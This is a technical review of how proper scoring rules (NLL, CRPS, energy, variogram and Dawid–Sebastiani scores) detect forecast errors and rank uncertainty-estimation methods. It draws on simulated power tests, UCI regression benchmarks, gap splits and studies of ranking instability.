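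One weakness of repeating inputs is that a real dataset usually has only one recorded label per input, so every repeat has the same label. This favours models that attribute their uncertainty to ignorance rather than noise. The problem is worse in regression, where a model that assumes no noise predicts identical outcomes for the same input, so its joint density at two identical values is infinite.

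Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, took a different approach to regression. They found that the joint log-likelihood of a random batch of test points depended almost entirely on the separate forecasts for each point. They therefore replaced every model's means and variances with those of a reference model and kept only its correlations between points:

$$\log \mathcal{N}\big(y \mid \mu_{\mathrm{ref}},\, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}})\, C\, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

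Here $C$ is the correlation matrix of the model under test. They also chose batches of five points that the reference model considered highly correlated, and used each model as the reference in turn. On eight UCI datasets, the average rank among seven methods, from 0 (best) to 6 (worst), was 1.82 for HMC, 1.91 for deep ensembles, 4.36 for Bayes by Backprop and 4.73 for Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout was the worst even though it did well on individual points. The formula assumes a joint Gaussian, so it compares only the correlations in the joint distribution.

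Whether joint scoring is worth the trouble depends on how people will use the model. By the chain rule,

$$-\log p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = -\sum_{i} \log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

so the joint NLL is the total NLL of a model that updates after every outcome. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies* therefore recommends the separate scores for a fixed model and the joint score for one that keeps learning (2022). *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) states a stronger result. A model can have a low NLL on single points and still support decisions no better than random guessing, whereas a low joint NLL ensures near-optimal ones.

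Observing two outcomes at the same input can also reveal epistemic uncertainty in regression. If a model has no epistemic uncertainty about the mean, its errors on the two outcomes should be uncorrelated. Any remaining covariance measures how much the true mean varies among inputs for which the model makes the same prediction. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) bases a method on this identity, but the method requires a model that can predict two outcomes jointly.

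### A test with 19 errors

Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, measured how often different scores detect known errors. They simulated a true distribution and a wrong forecast, and computed the difference between the two scores at each outcome. If this difference has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its average over $n$ outcomes is approximately normal. A test with a 5% rate of false alarms then detects the error with probability

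$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mu}{\sigma} - 1.645\right),$$

which is the power of the test. A score that ignores the error has a power of 0.05.

They set $n = 30$ and adjusted the size of every error until the NLL, computed from the exact densities, had a power of 0.8. This requires $\mu/\sigma = 0.454$. If the error is a shift in the mean of one standard normal variable, the shift must be 0.91, which gives an expected NLL gap of $0.91^2/2 = 0.41$ with a standard deviation of 0.91. If every variable shifts, the shift in each is 0.23 with 16 variables and 0.014 with 4,096. The errors are equally hard to detect with the NLL whatever the number of variables, so the experiment measures how much less power other scores have than the NLL.

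The table gives each score's best power across different numbers of forecast samples, averaged over problems with 16 to 4,096 variables. A range covers several versions of the same error, such as a spread that is too large or too small.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS, averaged over variables | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of one normal variable | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
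| Means of all normal variables | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Spread of one normal variable | 0.40–0.67 | 0.11–0.28 | 0.66–0.70 | 0.30–0.53 |
| Spread of all normal variables | 0.45–0.52 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.31–0.64 |
| Mean of one exponential variable | 0.69–0.71 | 0.63–0.75 | 0.34–0.47 | 0.29–0.43 |
| Means of all exponential variables | 0.70–0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.35–0.81 |
| Missing skewness | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
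| Missing correlations | 0.08 | 0.11–0.27 | 0.21–0.28 | 0.38–0.52 |
| Correlations that do not exist | 0.08–0.09 | 0.12–0.18 | 0.11–0.32 | 0.29–0.42 |
| One peak instead of two | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Two peaks instead of one | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Taking the best result over sample sizes raises the value expected by chance to slightly above 0.05, so scores with values of 0.07 to 0.10 detected practically nothing. A version of the energy score that uses each sample in only one pair needs less computation and did nearly as well as the full version.

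The CRPS and the energy score detect shifted means if the samples outnumber the variables. With up to 32 variables and at least 1,024 samples, both matched the NLL's power of 0.8. With fewer samples than variables, their power fell below 0.2, and they would have needed about 300 test outcomes instead of 30 to match the NLL. Sampling noise probably explains the threshold, because every variable adds noise to the estimated score, and with thousands of variables the noise can hide a shift in one of them. The variogram score has almost no power when all means shift by the same amount, because it depends only on differences between variables.

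No score detected missing correlations well. The Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses the forecast's mean vector and covariance matrix, reached a power of 0.8 only with 32 variables and 16,384 samples. The energy score reached a power of 0.5 only with 16 variables and at least 8,192 samples. To match the NLL, the energy and variogram scores would have needed hundreds or thousands of test outcomes.

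The scores may still detect a stronger dependence than the one in these tests, where the missing correlation between each pair of variables was 0.21 with 16 variables and only 0.0012 with 4,096. When Marcotte and colleagues increased the correlation in the 16-variable case, every score except the CRPS reached full power. The Dawid–Sebastiani and variogram scores did so at weaker correlations than the energy score.

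### The likelihood needs the right density

In the two tests with peaks, Marcotte and colleagues gave the two-peaked distribution and the single Gaussian the same mean vector and the same covariance matrix. The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only the mean and covariance of a prediction, so it could not distinguish the two distributions with any amount of test data.

These results count against both sides of the debate about Gaussian log-likelihoods. The moment-matched NLL ranks forecasts exactly as the Dawid–Sebastiani score does, so the NLL's 80% does not apply to it, only to an NLL computed from the exact density, including its peaks. But replacing the Gaussian NLL with the CRPS or the energy score did not help in these tests either. A mixture density network or a flow supplies the density that the NLL needs, as does an ensemble's full mixture if the ensemble has enough members. A kernel density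 estimate from samples would fail at these dimensions.

The loss of power is smaller in the tests with correlations. The data there are Gaussian, so the Dawid–Sebastiani score has the right form, but its power is still only about 0.3 to 0.5 because the covariance matrix has to be estimated from samples, which is impossible unless the samples outnumber the variables. A network that outputs an accurate covariance matrix would avoid this loss, but a network with one variance per output would not, because its Gaussian NLL ignores correlations.

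The peaks in these tests are also hard to see because the two centres are close together in each variable, which has little to do with multimodality. With 16 variables, the centres lie at $\pm 0.59$ in each variable and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so no single variable has two visible peaks. The peaks appear only along the diagonal, where all variables rise and fall together and the centres are 4.7 standard deviations apart.

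Two clear peaks in a single output are much easier to detect. In the example with peaks at $\pm 1$ and noise of 0.1, the correct forecast's CRPS is better than the matched Gaussian's by 0.08 on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of only 0.02 across outcomes. If the researcher computes the scores exactly, a handful of test points is enough to tell the forecasts apart.

### Solar power and two other datasets

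Marcotte and colleagues repeated the test on more realistic data. They trained a forecasting network called TACTiS on the output of solar power plants at ten-minute intervals and treated its learned distribution as the true distribution. Each forecast covered 12 hours and had 9,864 variables. They used 30 test windows and 100 forecast samples, both typical of such benchmarks.

They then introduced three errors that would cost an operator money. The operator has to choose up to 50 plants to keep running and to promise an amount of electricity for each period, with a penalty for falling short. Removing all correlations cut the profit by 2.3%, because the operator could no longer avoid choosing plants that share the same weather. Multiplying every forecast value by 1.05 cut it by 3.0%, and adding 0.05 to every value, where the average is about 3, cut it by 5.1%. The exact NLL had a power of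 practically 1 in every case. The powers of the other scores, with two further datasets, were:

| Dataset | Error | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, 9,864 variables | No correlations | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| | Multiplied by 1.05 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | Constant added | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Air pollution, 12,960 variables | No correlations | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
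| | Multiplied by 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| | Constant added | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Electricity, 8,880 variables | No correlations | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| | Multiplied by 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| | Constant added | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

These figures come from the study's appendix. The main text gives higher figures for the solar data: 0.85, 0.75 and 0.75 for the multiplied forecast, and 0.19 for the energy score when a constant is added. Even the lower figures are probably too high, because the researchers reused the same 100 samples to build each forecast, which left out some of the sampling noise.

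The energy and variogram scores detected the missing correlations in the solar data almost every time, even though there were about 100 times as many variables as samples. This is probably because the real correlations between nearby plants are much stronger than those in the simulated tests. The same error mostly went undetected in the air-pollution data, so a score's performance on one dataset is a poor guide to its power on another.

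Published comparisons of forecasting models usually have even less data. Marcotte and colleagues list six standard datasets with 240 to 60,000 variables, and five of them have only 5 or 7 test windows. By the power formula, reducing 30 windows to 7 lowers the exact NLL's power from 0.8 to about 0.33. Marcotte and colleagues recommend more test windows and more samples. The electricity dataset has 5,790 time points, but researchers typically test on 7 windows. Neighbouring windows are not independent, so extra ones add less power than the formula predicts.

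### Energy score or variogram score?

Earlier studies disagreed about which score best detects errors in the predicted dependence between variables. Pinson and Tastu found in 2013 that predicting no correlation between two perfectly correlated Gaussian variables changes the energy score by only 7%. Ziel and Berk found in 2019 that the energy score did best in their simulations.

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021) used more realistic distributions in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*. They fitted eight models to daily exchange rates, interest rates and commodity prices, with eight variables in each dataset. They treated each model in turn as the true distribution, drew 5,000 outcomes from it on the first date of every quarter, and scored all eight models on those outcomes. They compared the energy score with variogram scores of power $p = 0.5$,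 1 and 2.

One of their measures is the error rate, the share of single outcomes for which a wrong model scores better than the true one. When the true model's correlations changed from day to day, the error rate was 31–32% for the variogram score with $p = 0.5$, 39–42% for both the energy score and the variogram score with $p = 1$, and 50–54% for the variogram score with $p = 2$. They concluded that $p = 0.5$ works best in most settings.

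Their other measure, the ratio of the wrong models' average score to the true model's, averaged 1.23 for the energy score and 2.79, 5.30 and 78.13 for the three variogram scores in order of $p$. This ratio is a poor guide because adding a constant to a score changes the ratio but leaves every ranking the same, and the variogram score with the highest ratio also made the most errors. Adding a constant does not affect the power formula, which divides the difference between two scores by the standard deviation of that difference.

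The results for financial data agree with those of Marcotte and colleagues. Daily returns have means close to zero, so the models differ mainly in spread and dependence, which the variogram score detects relatively well. On the solar data, a forecast can be too high everywhere, and a researcher who used only the variogram score would miss this error, the most expensive of the three.

*WIRED* (2026), a more recent paper on forecasting several time series at once, supports some of these findings. It replaces its model of dependence with simpler ones. Removing the part that handles joint extremes changed the energy score by less than 0.1% and the variogram score by about 1%. As with the simulations, a small change could mean that the dependence model matters little or that the scores are barely sensitive to it.

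### Why distances lose detail

With many variables, the squared distance $s$ between two samples is a sum of many terms and varies little relative to its mean $c$. Over such a narrow range, the square root is almost a straight line:

$$\sqrt{s} \approx \sqrt{c} + \frac{s - c}{2\sqrt{c}}.$$

An energy score based on distances then behaves like one based on squared distances, which depends only on the forecast's mean. The slight curvature of the square root adds some sensitivity to the total variance. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) proves a related result for two-sample tests, showing that with many variables the energy distance detects only differences in the means and in the total variance.

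*Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2019) finds that summing absolute differences, instead of taking the straight-line distance, recovers power against any difference in the distributions of single variables. An energy score that uses this sum equals the CRPS summed over the variables. This matches the simulations, in which the CRPS had a power of 0.26 against missing skewness and the energy score 0.09. Neither the summed CRPS nor the straight-line energy score detects differences that exist only in the joint distribution.

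*Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) shows that, with enough samples, a suitably standardised kernel test can detect differences in covariance and in higher-order features. Finer differences require more samples relative to the number of variables.

### Scoring projections and aggregates

One can also reduce the forecast to a few quantities before scoring it. Pic and colleagues set out a general recipe. Take any function $T$ of the target vector, such as its sum, its largest component or the difference between two components. Apply $T$ to both the forecast and the outcome, and use a proper score on the results:

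$$S_T(F, y) = S\big(T(F), T(y)\big).$$

The new score is also proper. If the outcomes follow $G$, then $T(y)$ follows $T(G)$, and no forecast of $T(y)$ has a better expected score than $T(G)$. Weighted sums of such scores, with non-negative weights, are proper too. One example is the variogram score, which adds up squared errors for the expected differences between pairs of variables. A score based on a single transformation is usually not strictly proper, because forecasts that give $T(y)$ the same distribution get the same score even if they differ elsewhere.

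As Kanazawa notes, the energy score equals, up to a constant, the average CRPS over all one-dimensional projections of the target. This averaging makes the two peaks hard to detect in the test that places them along the diagonal, because nearly every projection looks like a single Gaussian. In units of the noise, a random projection typically has its peaks at about $\pm 0.59$ in 16 dimensions and about $\pm 0.04$ in 4,096.

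The sum of the variables lies exactly along the diagonal. Scaled so that its noise has a standard deviation of 1, the sum has peaks at about $\pm 2.36$. With 30 outcomes, the exactly computed CRPS of the sum detects the missing peak with a power of about 0.66, whatever the number of variables. It detects the missing positive correlations with a power of about 0.62 for 16 variables and up to 0.77 for thousands, because the correlations make the sum much more variable than the forecast implies. The average CRPS of the separate variables had a power of less than 0.1 in both tests.

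This works only if the researcher knows which projection to score. In another of the 19 tests, the correlations between variables alternate in sign, so their effects on the sum cancel. With many variables, the sum then has practically the same distribution as under independence. Only a sum that alternately adds and subtracts the variables would reveal the error. Researchers should choose the projection before seeing the results, because trying many and reporting whichever favours their own model would be misleading.

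The choice can come from knowledge of the application. In weather forecasts, the dependence between stations usually weakens with distance, and distant pairs mostly add noise to the variogram score. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) therefore computes the score only within groups of neighbouring stations. Other papers use transformations to check calibration. *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2026) ranks the outcome among the forecast samples in four ways, one designed for dependence, because a flat histogram for one ranking does not show that the whole distribution is right. The solar operator's penalty depends on the total output of the chosen plants in each period, so that total is the obvious quantity to use.

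## Does the choice of score change which method wins?

Researchers compute these scores mostly to rank methods, so the choice of score would matter little if every reasonable score put the same method first. The standard benchmark is a poor test of whether scores agree in this way, because its two usual scores nearly duplicate each other.

### The UCI contest

The benchmark consists of mostly small regression datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and Ryan Adams established it in their 2015 paper on probabilistic backpropagation, and the early papers on Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles followed it. *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) describes the usual protocol. The datasets have between 300 and 515,000 rows. For most of them, researchers draw 20 random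 train-test splits, train on each, and report the average test NLL and root mean squared error (RMSE). The second-largest dataset gets five splits, and the largest gets one.

*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019) argues that the contest rewards methods suited to few inputs and a single layer of 50 hidden units, while neural networks do best on large, high-dimensional data. The thesis *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* agrees, but warns against dropping regression altogether, because a regression forecast can be wrong by any amount. The contest is still in use, and the software library *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) includes a 50-unit network on Boston house prices and concrete strengths among its benchmarks.

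The usual pair of scores also contains less information than it seems to. Ober and Rasmussen (2019), in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression*, compared ten models on nine UCI datasets. Most were neural linear models, which are ordinary networks whose last layer is an exact Bayesian linear regression. The same model had the best average rank by log-likelihood and by RMSE. If a Gaussian forecast has the best constant width, its log-likelihood depends only on the RMSE. For the model that came second by log-likelihood, the values implied by the RMSE are close to the reported ones (higher is better):

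| Dataset | RMSE | Log-likelihood implied by the RMSE | Reported log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 3.05 | −2.53 | −2.59 |
| Concrete | 5.17 | −3.06 | −3.15 |
| Energy | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.61 |
| Kin8nm | 0.07 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Power | 3.73 | −2.74 | −2.75 |
| Protein | 3.94 | −2.79 | −2.80 |
| Wine | 0.63 | −0.96 | −0.97 |
| Yacht | 0.55 | −0.82 | −1.13 |

The two differ by less than 0.1 nats except on Yacht, the smallest dataset. (On the ninth dataset, Naval, the RMSE rounds to zero.) A well-tuned model's log-likelihood on random splits is therefore mostly determined by its RMSE, which helps explain why the two scores agreed on the winner.

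### Holding out the middle

Random splits put test points among the training points, where a model needs little uncertainty about its weights. Foong, Li and colleagues therefore built "gap splits" from the same datasets in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). They sorted the rows by one input, held out the middle third for testing, trained on the rest, and repeated this for each input.

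They mainly wanted to test mean-field variational inference, which gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. On the random splits it was among the best methods. On seven of the nine datasets the gap splits changed little, but on Energy and Naval the results collapsed. These are the log-likelihoods for networks with one hidden layer, including a single network that Ober and Rasmussen trained on the same splits:

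| Method | Energy, random | Energy, gap | Naval, random | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | −0.75 | −42.4 | 6.04 | −1,962 |
| Single network | −1.02 | −67.8 | 5.75 | −886 |
| Full-covariance variational inference | −1.42 | −16.4 | 3.82 | −2.0 |
| Linearised Laplace | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |
| Single network (Ober and Rasmussen) | −0.87 | −4.1 | 5.19 | −12.1 |

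Foong and colleagues prove why independent weights cause this in a simple case. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output $\phi(a) = \max(0,a)$, and let only the output weights $W_i$ and the output bias $b$ be uncertain. If these are independent, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[y(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[W_i]\,\phi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b].$$

Each $a_i$ is linear in $x$, so each $\phi(a_i)^2$ is zero up to some point and then rises as a parabola, which makes it convex. Their sum is also convex, so between two clusters of data it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. The network therefore can't be more uncertain in the gap than it is at both clusters. To be more uncertain there, it would need weights that vary together, so that the function could vary in the gap while still passing through the data.

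The size of the failure depends partly on tuning. Ober and Rasmussen trained a single network with the same architecture as Foong and colleagues' ReLU network, but searched its training settings more thoroughly. Their network scored about 870 nats better on Naval and did at least as well as linearised Laplace, the method Foong and colleagues recommended. Ober and Rasmussen still count these results as failures.

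On the gap splits, the choice of score can change which method wins. Ober and Rasmussen trained one version of the neural linear model by maximising the marginal likelihood with a penalty on large weights. On Naval's gap splits, its two-layer form had an RMSE of 0.01, half that of the single network with one hidden layer, but its log-likelihood was about −12,295, against −12 for the single network. A forecast of the right width would have scored about 3.2 with an RMSE of 0.01, so the low score came almost entirely from intervals that were far too narrow. On the random splits, this model's log-likelihood on Naval was among the best, at 8.58.

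A later paper, *ELBOing Stein* (2024), holds out only the middle 10% and uses a self-tuning form of HMC as the gold standard. The narrower gap is presumably an easier test.

### Fifty redraws of the training data

These rankings might also change with a new draw of the training data. Qishi Zhan and colleagues tested this for small training sets in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (April 2026). They compared six methods: a single network with mean and variance outputs, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, SWAG, Bayes by Backprop, and conformal prediction with a Gaussian fitted to each interval. They used one synthetic dataset and four from UCI (Energy, Concrete, Kin8nm and Yacht). For each training size from 30 to 500 points, as far as the dataset allowed, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each, and scored it on a fixed test set.

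They then fitted a hierarchical model to the scores. The score of method $m$ on redraw $i$ is

$$y_{m,i} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_m + \gamma_i,\ \sigma_m^2), \qquad \gamma_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_\gamma^2), \qquad \mu_m \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_0,\tau^2).$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the method's true average score, $\gamma_i$ is the difficulty that redraw $i$ poses for every method, and $\sigma_m$ is the method's own variability. The last distribution pulls noisy averages towards a common value. The probability that dropout beats ensembles is the share of posterior samples in which its $\mu$ is lower. Zhan and colleagues treat values above 0.95 or below 0.05 as strong evidence. For the CRPS, the probabilities are:

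| Training points | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

On the synthetic data, ensembles are almost certainly better with 30 training points and dropout is almost certainly better with 50. On Energy the order changes the other way, from dropout to ensembles, as the training set grows. On Concrete, 50 redraws are not enough to tell which of the two is better at any training size, since the figure at 500 points is 0.945 before rounding. Bayes by Backprop did better than both on Concrete from 100 points upwards, with a lower CRPS.

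The hierarchical model contributes little to these conclusions. Zhan and colleagues write that the average scores don't show the reversal on the synthetic data, but they do. The ensembles have the lower CRPS at 30 points (0.223 against dropout's 0.240), and dropout has the lower CRPS at 50 (0.192 against 0.206). With 50 redraws, the model barely pulls the estimates towards a common value, and an ordinary comparison of the two averages at 30 points also gives dropout a probability of about 0.01 of being better.

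Certainty about an average doesn't mean that one more experiment would agree with it. Zhan and colleagues therefore also compute a minimum detectable difference, the true gap at which a new run of each method would show the right order 80% of the time:

$$\mathrm{MDD} = z_{0.8}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_A-\mu_B \mid y) + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}.$$

At 50 synthetic points it is 0.021, while the observed gap between dropout and ensembles is 0.015. A new run would put dropout ahead only 72% of the time, although its average is almost certainly better. (The appendix gives $z_{0.8}$ as 1.28, which is the value for 90%, but the reported numbers fit the correct value of 0.84.)

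The measure applies to a single run, but researchers who follow the UCI protocol average over 20 runs. If the 20 redraws were independent, averaging would shrink the random error by a factor of about 4.5, and an experiment would detect a gap of 0.015 more than 99% of the time. Real splits overlap, so the true rate is lower. On Yacht, for example, the redraws of 100 points all come from the same 215 rows.

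The Concrete results may also have an unrelated problem. The 90% conformal intervals covered 93% of outcomes with 30 training points but only 59% with 500. Split conformal prediction can't fall that far short on average if the test points resemble the training points. Either the fixed test set differs from the rest of the data, perhaps because the file's rows are sorted, or the calibration is faulty. If the test set differs, the comparison on Concrete measures how well the methods extrapolate.

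### Is the steadier score the better one?

Zhan and colleagues recommend the CRPS as the main score because it varied much less between redraws than the NLL. At 50 synthetic points, dropout had a CRPS of 0.192 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and an NLL of 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.33. They also call coverage unreliable at this size, because its standard deviation was 4.7 percentage points for dropout and 16.9 for SWAG.

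A score with a small standard deviation is useful only if the gaps between methods aren't equally small. The relevant quantity is the gap divided by its standard deviation, as in the power formula of Marcotte and colleagues. The next table gives this ratio for dropout against ensembles, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations by treating the two methods' results as independent. A positive number means dropout is ahead, and coverage counts as better when it is closer to 90%.

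| Training points | CRPS | NLL | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

With 50 or more points, the NLL and coverage separate the two methods much better than the CRPS does. At 50 points, dropout would come out ahead in a single new run about 97% of the time by NLL and 73% by CRPS. These percentages are rough because the NLL isn't symmetrically distributed, but the differences are large.

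The likely reason is that the ensembles are overconfident, and the CRPS penalises overconfidence lightly. Their 90% intervals covered 58% of outcomes at 50 training points and 56% at 500. The average width of these intervals fell from 0.64 at 30 points to 0.44 at 500. If the targets were standardised, as the size of the CRPS suggests, the noise alone would require intervals about 0.71 wide. The ensembles' NLL stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every training size. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to a structural property of Gaussian mixtures, but the shrinking intervals seem a simpler explanation.

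The single network is a more extreme case. Its predicted variance collapsed in training, so at 50 points its 90% intervals contained almost no outcomes. Its NLL exceeded a million, but its CRPS was 0.277, only 44% worse than dropout's, because the CRPS of a forecast with no width is just the absolute error. This failure matters to a user who plans to rely on the intervals, and the NLL is unstable partly because it is so sensitive to it.

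The NLL still isn't a good measure of how bad the collapse is. To limit the penalty, Zhan and colleagues raised every predicted standard deviation below 0.05 to that value, which gave the single network an NLL of 28.9. With a limit of 0.1, the same forecasts would have an NLL of about 6. The network ranks last by NLL in either case, but how far behind it is depends on an arbitrary limit.

The results at 50 synthetic points also show how much the ranking depends on the score. Three scores pick three different winners:

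| Method | CRPS | NLL | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | **0.192** | 0.96 | 68.9% | 0.65 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.202 | 2.15 | 56.9% | 0.49 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.206 | 2.38 | 58.3% | 0.57 |
| Conformal, as a Gaussian | 0.240 | **0.62** | 92.8% | 1.68 |
| Single network | 0.277 | 28.88 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| SWAG | 1.287 | 1.84 | **89.3%** | 5.83 |

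SWAG has the best coverage, but its intervals are about nine times as wide as dropout's. It has by far the worst CRPS and comes third by NLL, and its figures leave out the 12% of runs that failed to converge. The conformal method wins by NLL because its Gaussians are wide enough, although its predictions are less accurate than dropout's. At 500 points, dropout wins by both CRPS and NLL, so some of the disagreement between the scores disappears with more data.

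Even closely related scores can rank methods differently. The CRPS is an average of interval scores over all levels, but its ranking often differed from that of the interval score Zhan and colleagues computed. They measured agreement between the two rankings by Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The median $\tau$ was 0.58 at 30 points and about 0.75 at 500. Six methods form 15 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.75 means that about 13 pairs have the same order under both scores.

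### When training fails

The CRPS is stable across runs only when training works. *A Tale of Two Variances*, by the same group, extended the experiment to six datasets and training sizes from 10 to 2,000. On several real datasets, the CRPS of single networks and ensembles became erratic at intermediate sizes. On the Seoul Bike data with 100 training points, a single network's CRPS typically differed from its 50-run average by 94%, and only 6% of runs came within 10% of that average. For dropout, the typical difference on that dataset never exceeded 17%.

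These failures can change how the methods rank. On Kin8nm with 500 points, dropout had a CRPS of 0.24 and the ensembles 0.53, but with 2,000 points both had 0.19. Training the single network with the $\beta$-NLL instead of the Gaussian NLL removed the erratic peak on Kin8nm, while extra restarts and longer training helped only partly. Rankings at 500 points may therefore reflect a training problem that is easy to fix.

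The group also found that the variance between runs predicts the error of a single run almost perfectly for the CRPS, but only sometimes for the NLL. This is weaker evidence against the NLL than it looks, because they define the error of a single run as the standard deviation divided by the average score. For the CRPS, which is always positive, this ratio must rise with the variance unless the averages differ greatly. An average NLL can be close to zero or negative, and its zero point depends on the units of the target, so dividing by it has no clear meaning.

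### Other rankings that change

*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest recent example of scores disagreeing on large datasets. Its method, GAPA, adds uncertainty to the activations of a trained network without changing its point predictions. GAPA had the best NLL and CRPS on datasets of flight delays and song release years, but the scores disagreed on a dataset of taxi rides. The table includes a calibration measure for the predicted quantiles, and lower is better in every column. ELLA and VaLLA are fast versions of the linearised Laplace approximation.

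| Method | NLL | CRPS | Quantile calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAPA | **3.11** | 4.04 | **0.10** |
| VaLLA | 3.23 | 3.98 | 0.14 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.63 | **3.38** | 0.96 |
| Single network | 3.78 | 3.76 | 0.21 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.85 | 4.59 | 0.95 |
| ELLA | 3.89 | 3.68 | 0.22 |

ELLA has the worst NLL in the study and the second-best CRPS. (The text names ELLA as the best by CRPS, but the ensemble's value is lower.) GAPA has the best NLL and the second-worst CRPS. GAPA makes the same point predictions as the single network, so its NLL must be 0.66 nats better than the single network's, and its CRPS 7% worse, because of the spread of its forecasts. Outliers may be the cause, because they favour wide forecasts under the Gaussian NLL and narrow ones under the CRPS. Bergna and colleagues may have calculated the calibration figures for dropout and the ensemble differently from the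 rest, since both are above 0.93 on all three datasets and no other method exceeds 0.43.

In other studies the choice of score also changes the ranking of methods, but less sharply. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compares deep ensembles with a variant whose members share most of their weights. The variant had the lowest NLL on both time-series datasets, but the deep ensemble was better calibrated on one of them. On the other, Monte Carlo dropout had the worst NLL, although it was about as well calibrated as the deep ensemble. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), a network trained by variational inference had smaller errors than a deep ensemble, but the ensemble had the better NLL. The researchers chose the ensemble as the best method overall, which gives the NLL more weight than the errors.

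The disagreements are partly predictable, because the CRPS penalizes forecasts that are too wide more than those that are too narrow, and the Gaussian NLL does the opposite. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) proves that the CRPS and the energy score penalize overly wide forecasts more whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as forecast and truth differ only in scale. The paper also ranks the top entries in two forecasting competitions, one on Covid-19 and one on retail sales, and the order depends on which of the two scores it uses. If a method wins by CRPS but loses by NLL, the first thing to check is therefore whether its intervals are too narrow.
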